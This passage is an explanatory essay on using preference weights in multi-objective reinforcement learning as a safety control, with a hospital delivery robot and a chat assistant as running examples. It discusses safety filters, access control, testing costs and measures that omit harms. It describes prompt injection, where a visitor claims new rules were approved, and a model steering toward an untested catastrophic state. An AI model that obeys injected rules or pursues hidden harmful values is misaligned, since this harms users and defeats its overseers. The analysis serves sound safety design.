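Training for one score at a time also exaggerates the conflict. In Agnihotri and colleagues' tests, a model trained only for helpfulness scored 0.76 on helpfulness and −0.23 on harmlessness, while a model trained only for harmlessness scored −0.79 and 0.42. Compared with the first model, MOPO scored lower on helpfulness by 24% of that score's range and higher on harmlessness by 62% of its range.

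Different methods can produce very different responses at the same setting. With a weight of 0.8 on helpfulness, Gupta and colleagues asked models how to use a fake identity to get a job as a bank teller. Rewards-in-Context and the model trained by ordinary reinforcement learning both suggested a false CV, while MO-ODPO advised against the plan and listed the risks. Whether MO-ODPO's response is less helpful depends on whether the raters whose judgments trained the reward model considered what the user asked for or what would serve the user well.

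Researchers could check how much of a helpfulness-harmlessness curve reflects a real trade-off by plotting results for harmless and dangerous requests separately and having people score the responses. If harmlessness scores still rise on the harmless requests as helpfulness falls, the scorers should be able to name the harm the model avoided.

Even a perfect reward model would not resolve the conflict in the painkiller question, because the nurse and the distressed visitor may type the same words, and the best response to one is wrong for the other. The hospital can still treat them differently by using one preference setting for the ward and another for the public website.

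## Using the setting as a safety control

A hospital relies on the preference setting to prevent harm when it gives nurses and website visitors different chat settings, or makes its robot more cautious during visiting hours. Whether that is wise depends on what other safeguards protect people from the policy's behaviour.

### What a setting offers

The main advantage is that the hospital can change the trade-off without training a new policy. *Adaptive Alignment* (2024) argues that a single fixed compromise can't account for differences between users and situations, and goes out of date as preferences change. *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Vamplew, Hayes and colleagues, 2024) recommends multi-objective methods for the same purpose.

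In *Preference-Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Tactical Decision Making in Heavy-Duty Vehicles*, Pathare, Laine and Haghir Chehreghani (2026) trained one policy online, in a simulator, to drive a truck on a highway, and priced collisions, driver time and energy in euros. On 3 kilometres of empty road, the slowest setting on the Pareto front that finished the trip averaged 19 metres per second and cost €1.63 in energy and €2.20 in driver time. The fastest averaged 23 metres per second and cost €2.35 in energy and €1.80 in driver time. If the price of electricity rises, the haulier can switch to a slower setting the same day.

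The front also lets people see the trade-off between reward and safety before they choose a setting. In the first section's table, going from the cautious style to the moderate one adds ten deliveries and two collisions, or five deliveries per extra collision. Going from moderate to fast adds six deliveries and five collisions, or only 1.2 deliveries per extra collision. A ward manager can decide whether either trade-off is acceptable.

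A setting is also easy to record. If the log shows who changed it and when, investigators can tell after an accident whether someone had chosen a faster setting or the robot had driven badly at a cautious one.

Finally, staff can ask for more caution at any time, and the policy receives the new setting at its next decision. This is useful when a corridor fills with visitors, but it doesn't replace a stop button, because a learned policy may keep moving even at its most cautious setting.

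### What may be traded and what may not

*Pluralistic AI Alignment Requires Inference-Time Multi-Objective Control*, a position paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, separates objectives that people may trade against each other from constraints that should hold regardless of preference. Offline multi-objective learning provides methods for handling the objectives, and offline safe reinforcement learning provides methods for handling the constraints. Because nobody can retrain a large model for every combination of preferences, the paper proposes moving control from training to deployment. Training would produce reusable representations of the objectives and of safety, and operators would then choose among trade-offs.

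*Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) gives a formal version for language models. In simplified notation, training should

maximise Σ_k w_k J_k(π) − β KL(π ‖ π₀), subject to J_j(π) ≥ b_j for every constrained objective j.

Users choose the weights w for the objectives in the first sum, while the thresholds b_j stay fixed. The KL term keeps the model close to its starting point π₀.

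For the hospital robot, deliveries, battery use and noise clearly belong in the weighted group. Safety belongs partly in both groups, because the hospital may accept another scraped door frame for ten more deliveries, but not another injured visitor. If one safety weight covers both kinds of harm, an operator who lowers it also gives up some protection against injuries.

The thresholds apply to averages, as an expected-cost budget does, so a model can meet them and still give some very harmful responses. Chebyshev scalarisation alone doesn't keep critical objectives such as safety above a mandatory threshold, although *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (2026) credits it with doing so. In the earlier example with ten trips per shift, raising the reward weight from 0.5 to 0.9 lowers the average safety score from 5 to 1, and the formula doesn't stop it from falling further.

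### Limits outside the policy

A limit on expected cost cannot guarantee that each action is safe. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of learning in robots and other machines, therefore recommends that the policy only propose actions and that an independent mechanism decide whether the machine carries them out.

*Towards Safe World Models* (2026) describes three kinds of mechanism. A *shield* rejects or replaces an unsafe command. A *safety filter* changes a command as little as possible to make it meet a safety condition. *Runtime assurance* monitors the learned controller and switches to a trusted backup when the machine leaves the conditions in which the controller is allowed to operate. Runtime assurance needs a working backup and a rule for switching, since an alarm alone leaves the learned controller running.

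Suppose the robot brakes at 1 metre per second squared after a delay of 0.1 seconds. From a speed of v metres per second, it needs 0.1v + v²/2 metres to stop. If its sensors can detect only 1 metre of clear floor at the blind corner, a filter has to cap its speed at about 1.3 metres per second. When the policy outputs 1.5 at the fast setting, the filter lowers it to 1.3, and when it outputs 0.6 at the cautious setting, the filter doesn't change it. The operator can still choose how carefully the robot drives, but only within the cap. The cap has to be lower if people might be walking towards the robot, because the calculation assumes that nobody is.

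*Safe Execution of RL Policies Via Acceleration-Based CBF-QP Constraint Enforcement* (2026) applies such a filter to the motor torques that a learned policy requests. At every control step, the filter finds the permitted torques that depart least from the policy's objective, without retraining the policy. This works only while some permitted torque exists, and a robot going too fast to stop may have none. *Predictive* filters therefore check, before accepting a command, that the robot would still have a feasible path to a safe state.

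Pathare and colleagues gave their truck both a safety objective and a filter on lane changes. The filter forbids a lane change, which takes four seconds, unless the truck will have enough distance from the vehicles ahead in both lanes and the one behind in the new lane. When they trained a version without the filter, fewer settings on the front were free of collisions. The preference for safety did not replace the filter, even though the simulator's penalty for a collision was €1,000 and its reward for a completed trip was only €4.41.

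A filter can fail too. *Physical AI* says it needs valid constraints, an answer in time, and failures that are sufficiently independent of the policy's. If the robot's policy and filter share one camera, a dirty lens impairs both. When Zhang and colleagues had a chat model check its own responses, it missed more than half of the helpful but unsafe ones. Filtering with GPT-4o instead removed all of them without losing any safe responses. That result is inflated because GPT-4o also judged the test, but it still shows how much safety is lost with a weak checker.

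*Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (2026) proposes using runtime shields for language models as well. But text has no physical quantity like braking distance for a shield to check, so the checker often has to be another learned model. The hospital then needs evidence that this model works on the kinds of messages its patients send.

#### Stating a risk instead of a weight

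Where no exact rule exists, the operator can at least state how much risk is acceptable. *Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) starts with a policy known to be safe and a less cautious, untested one. The user sets a tolerance α for the expected loss, and the method calculates how far behaviour may move from the safe policy towards the untested one.

The calculation estimates a bolder policy's risk from the safe policy's records. Suppose the safe policy took a corner fast in 100 of 1,000 runs and collided in ten of those, but never collided when it went slowly. Its collision risk is 1%. If the bolder policy would take the corner fast 30% of the time, each fast record counts three times as much, and the estimated risk is 3%. With a tolerance of 2%, the robot may take the corner fast about 20% of the time, though this limit doesn't yet account for the small number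 of records.

Prinster and colleagues start with the most cautious candidate and work towards riskier ones. They accept a candidate only if it and every more cautious one they evaluated pass the risk check, which includes a margin for the limited data. They prove that this keeps the expected loss within the tolerance for a finite number of records. Simply estimating the risk of many candidates and choosing the riskiest that looks safe would favour candidates whose risk the data understate.

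This is the best available answer to the objection that a setting guarantees only an average. If the loss is 1 for a shift with more than six collisions and 0 otherwise, its expected value is the chance of such a shift, so the hospital can limit that chance directly. The tolerance is also a setting that an operator can change without retraining.

The guarantee assumes that the environment does not change, and it still permits some bad shifts. It also suits chat models better than robots, because a response to a question is one choice, while a robot's shift contains thousands. If the bolder policy makes each of 1,000 recorded actions 1% more likely, the record of that shift gets about 21,000 times as much weight, so a few records determine the estimate.

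### Harms missing from the cost

The robot's setting affects the collisions recorded in the log. Waiting in front of a fire door or frightening patients by passing too close does not lower the robot's safety score. The safest setting may even make obstruction worse, because a robot that avoids collisions by stopping spends more time in the way.

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2021) gives a general reason to expect such problems. It models a system that optimises a measure of only some of the things people value, when all those things compete for limited resources. If the optimisation settles on a final state, everything the measure omits ends up at its minimum.

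In the truck experiment, for example, two settings on the front averaged 1.6 and 1.8 metres per second on the empty road. At these settings, the truck covered less than 400 of its 3,000 metres before time ran out, and it had no collisions because there was nothing to hit. On a real highway, a truck moving at walking pace would endanger drivers coming up behind it.

Adding the missing harms to the log helps but may not be enough. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) reports an objection from the philosopher Sven Neth that a measure can respond to everything people value and still be wrong because it is too simple. The paper then identifies conditions under which such measures also lead to catastrophe when a system optimises them hard enough.

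They recommend limiting the optimisation itself. A *quantilizer*, for example, chooses from the top fraction of actions instead of always taking the best one. A policy that stays close to recorded driving is limited in a similar way. If the hospital's drivers never blocked a fire door, a policy that copies them probably won't either, even though no safety cost penalises it. This is a reason to train from good records rather than search at length for the highest score, and to use a strong penalty for leaving the data.

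### Unfamiliar states and extreme settings

Copying the drivers helps less when the robot encounters something they never did, such as building work or a new type of bed. Teoh, Varakantham and Vamplew (2025), in *On Generalization Across Environments In Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, tested leading methods in environments with different starting states and dynamics. In each environment, they divided the hypervolume of the policy's front by that of the best front available, so a score of 1 means the two were equal. The methods generalised only to a limited extent. Since hypervolume does not depend on which setting produced which result, the settings may have been even less reliable than the fronts.

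Settings can be unfamiliar to the policy as well. *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026) points out that even when a learner draws preferences from the whole range during training, some regions are harder than others and remain undertrained, and that these regions differ from task to task. It proposes training for the worst case by choosing, from a family of preference distributions, the one on which the policy does worst. Bonin and colleagues found that relabelling can further narrow the range the policy covers.

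The hospital can avoid much of this risk by offering only settings that its records cover well, and by letting a backup take over when the sensors detect conditions unlike those in training. But the emergency setting lies at the end of the range, where coverage is often worst. A simple controller that moves slowly at a fixed speed is a better emergency mode than an untested safety weight of 1.

### Who can move the setting

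A conditioned network that drives carefully at one setting can still drive fast at another. Likewise, a chat model that gives harmless responses at one setting can give harmful ones at another, and one of the training methods in the previous section is designed to make the model less harmless when the weight on harmlessness is zero. Anyone who gains access to the preference input can select the less safe behaviour.

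Zhang and colleagues therefore propose letting only authorised people, such as an organisation's safety experts, write the description of allowed content. The model's provider reviews it and changes it where necessary. Other users get an interface with the approved description built in and cannot access the adjustable model. In the hospital, the pharmacy might write the description for nurses, while website visitors could use only the public version.

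Reviewers can't tell from a description alone whether the model will do what it should. Zhang and colleagues state that their model "does not achieve perfect control". It produced forbidden content most often in the catch-all category of "other harms". Before approving a description, a reviewer should test the model with requests from this category and with requests that the description only partly allows.

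Users may also try to change the description through their own messages, an attack known as *prompt injection*. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge the risk and point to four general safety benchmarks, on which their model gave safe responses 98.7% of the time on average, the same as before training. But those tests used only an ordinary system message, so they provide little evidence of how the model would respond to a visitor who writes that the pharmacy has approved new rules.

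The robot's software can reject any setting outside the permitted range, but this doesn't help if someone copies the network and runs it without that software. If theft is a serious concern, engineers could train a second network to imitate the first only at the permitted settings, and deploy that one instead.

#### Advice that an attacker can also read

Access control would matter even if the model were perfect. Mattsson, Berker and colleagues (2026), in *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety*, asked whether a sufficiently clever AI could help well-meaning people without helping those who want to harm them. In their example, Claude Opus 5.5 refused to help a user make a coworker unhappy, but it listed likely tactics when the user claimed to be the intended victim, which an aggressor can also claim.

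Their main model is a game between a defender and an attacker, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. Both know the payoffs but may lack the computing power to find their best strategies. An AI with no such limit gives them advice. The attacker can solve every problem that the defender can, as well as systems of linear equations. The theorem states that these three conditions cannot all hold:

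- The advice enables the defender to find her best strategy in every game.
- In at least one game, the attacker cannot find his.
- Both players receive the same advice and everything they need to interpret it.

If the defender can find her best strategy from the advice, the attacker can too. He can then find his own best strategy by solving a system of linear equations, which researchers believe is easier than solving the game from scratch. This proof covers almost all games, namely those without certain exact ties.

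A second model concerns information instead of computing power. A treasure lies in one of two places, and each player searches one. If both or neither find it, each gets half its value. Without advice, each player gets half on average. If only the defender learns the location, she gets three quarters on average. If the advice is public, both players go to the right place and she gets half.

The setting alone therefore cannot distinguish a nurse from an impostor in the hospital's chat assistant. The login distinguishes them, and the setting only determines what each group receives. Visitors to the public website who type the same words get the same treatment. Mattsson and colleagues suggest vetting users or asking follow-up questions that a genuine defender could answer more easily. They add that an attacker may invent suitable answers, or behave well for a while to get valuable advice later.

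The theorem does not show how much help the hospital must give up to gain a given amount of safety. Its first condition requires perfect help in every game, while its second is met if the attacker fails in a single game, so the theorem leaves open whether slightly imperfect help could stop many attackers. In another example from the paper, the AI reveals its information only when the defender alone can use it, which raises her average from a half to three quarters even though the advice is public.

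The theorem also does not prove that the measured curves of helpfulness against harmlessness are unavoidable, since those depend on the reward models and on how well a model was trained. It has little bearing on a visitor in distress, who is not an opponent in a game, or on a delivery robot, which gives no advice.

### What good behaviour leaves unknown

Changing the setting changes what a policy does, but it doesn't show what the policy would pursue in other situations. Cross and colleagues give the example of a system that controls two railway switches. People value three of the four possible switch positions at 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and the fourth, which makes two trains crash, at 0. The system assigns the same values to the first three but assigns 1 to the crash. A test that covers only the first three positions finds nothing wrong, but the system then steers for the crash.

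Ten switches have 1,024 possible positions. Cross and colleagues prove that if people consider no position perfect, one disagreement anywhere is enough to let a catastrophic system through. They show that this is possible, but not how likely it is. They assume a system that can bring about whichever state it values most, and they do not show that ordinary training would produce such values.

This is a minor worry for a delivery robot, because it can take few actions, a filter can block the worst of them, and a policy trained to copy drivers has little capacity to work toward a disastrous outcome. The worry is greater for systems that can do more, because tests cover a smaller share of what they can do. If a model becomes more cautious whenever the operator raises a weight, this shows that it responds to the weight in the situations tested, but is no evidence that it would avoid the same harms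 in situations where nobody had thought to measure them.

### What testing costs

Suppose the hospital wants to permit 11 safety weights, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, and counts any shift with an injury as a failure. If the true failure rate at one setting is p, the chance of no failures in 300 independent shifts is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. At p = 1% this is 4.9%, so 300 injury-free shifts would show with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1%. Testing all 11 settings this way would take 3,300 shifts, or about three years for one robot working three shifts a day.

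| Settings offered | Test episodes | Possible switches between settings |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 900 | 6 |
| 11 | 3,300 | 110 |
| 66 (three objectives, steps of 0.1) | 19,800 | 4,290 |

These numbers are low for several reasons. One is that the 95% confidence applies to each setting separately. If all 11 had a failure rate of 1%, the chance that at least one passes would be 42%. Reducing that chance to 5% would take 537 shifts per setting, or 5,907 in total.

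The hospital can use fewer shifts by fixing the order of the settings in advance, testing the most cautious first and stopping at the first failure. It then permits only the settings that passed. The first setting with an unacceptable rate has at most a 5% chance of passing, and if it fails, testing stops. The chance of approving any unacceptable setting is therefore also at most 5%, with 300 shifts per setting.

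If the robot behaves well at 0.2 and 0.3, that does not prove that it will behave well at 0.25, because the continuity results described earlier apply to an ideal target, not to a trained network. The last column of the table shows another gap. Staff will change the setting mid-shift, and the robot may behave differently during the change.

Research evaluations are much smaller. Pathare and colleagues tested 500 settings with five episodes each and kept the settings that had no collisions. At the same confidence level, five episodes without a collision are compatible with a collision rate as high as 45% of trips. Five episodes per setting are enough to draw a trade-off curve, but too few to justify approving a truck.

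A simulator can run thousands of episodes, but the failure rate in simulation may differ from the rate in the hospital. To rule out an injury rate above one in 10,000 shifts, the hospital needs about 30,000 shifts without an injury at each setting. For harms that must be this rare, setting a speed limit that engineers can verify by calculation is far more practical than relying on trials.

### A procedure for deployment

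1. **Fix the permitted range.** Offer a few named settings that the training data cover, and leave out any that another setting beats on every objective. The software should reject all other values. Write down which harms no setting may trade for reward.
2. **Enforce those limits outside the policy.** Use separate sensors where possible, and test the filter by sending it dangerous commands. Log every intervention. If the filter has to step in often at one setting, withdraw that setting, since the policy is relying on the filter to drive safely.
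3. **Test every permitted setting, with the filter running.** Begin in a simulator, then continue under supervision with the most cautious setting first. Include changes of setting during an episode. For a chat model, include messages that try to change the setting.
4. **Make caution easier than speed.** Any member of staff should be able to choose a more cautious tested setting. A move in the other direction should need an authorised person and expire at the end of the shift.
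5. **Record each change.** The log should show the old and new settings, the time, the person and the reason, next to the incidents and near misses that followed. The hospital can then compare accident rates between settings, allowing for the fact that staff choose caution when the corridors are busy.
6. **Retest after updates.** All settings share the same parameters, so retraining to improve one can change the others, and the 300 clean shifts of the old network no longer count. New sensors, a changed filter or a rebuilt ward also call for new tests. Until they are complete, the hospital should keep the old version or use the backup controller.
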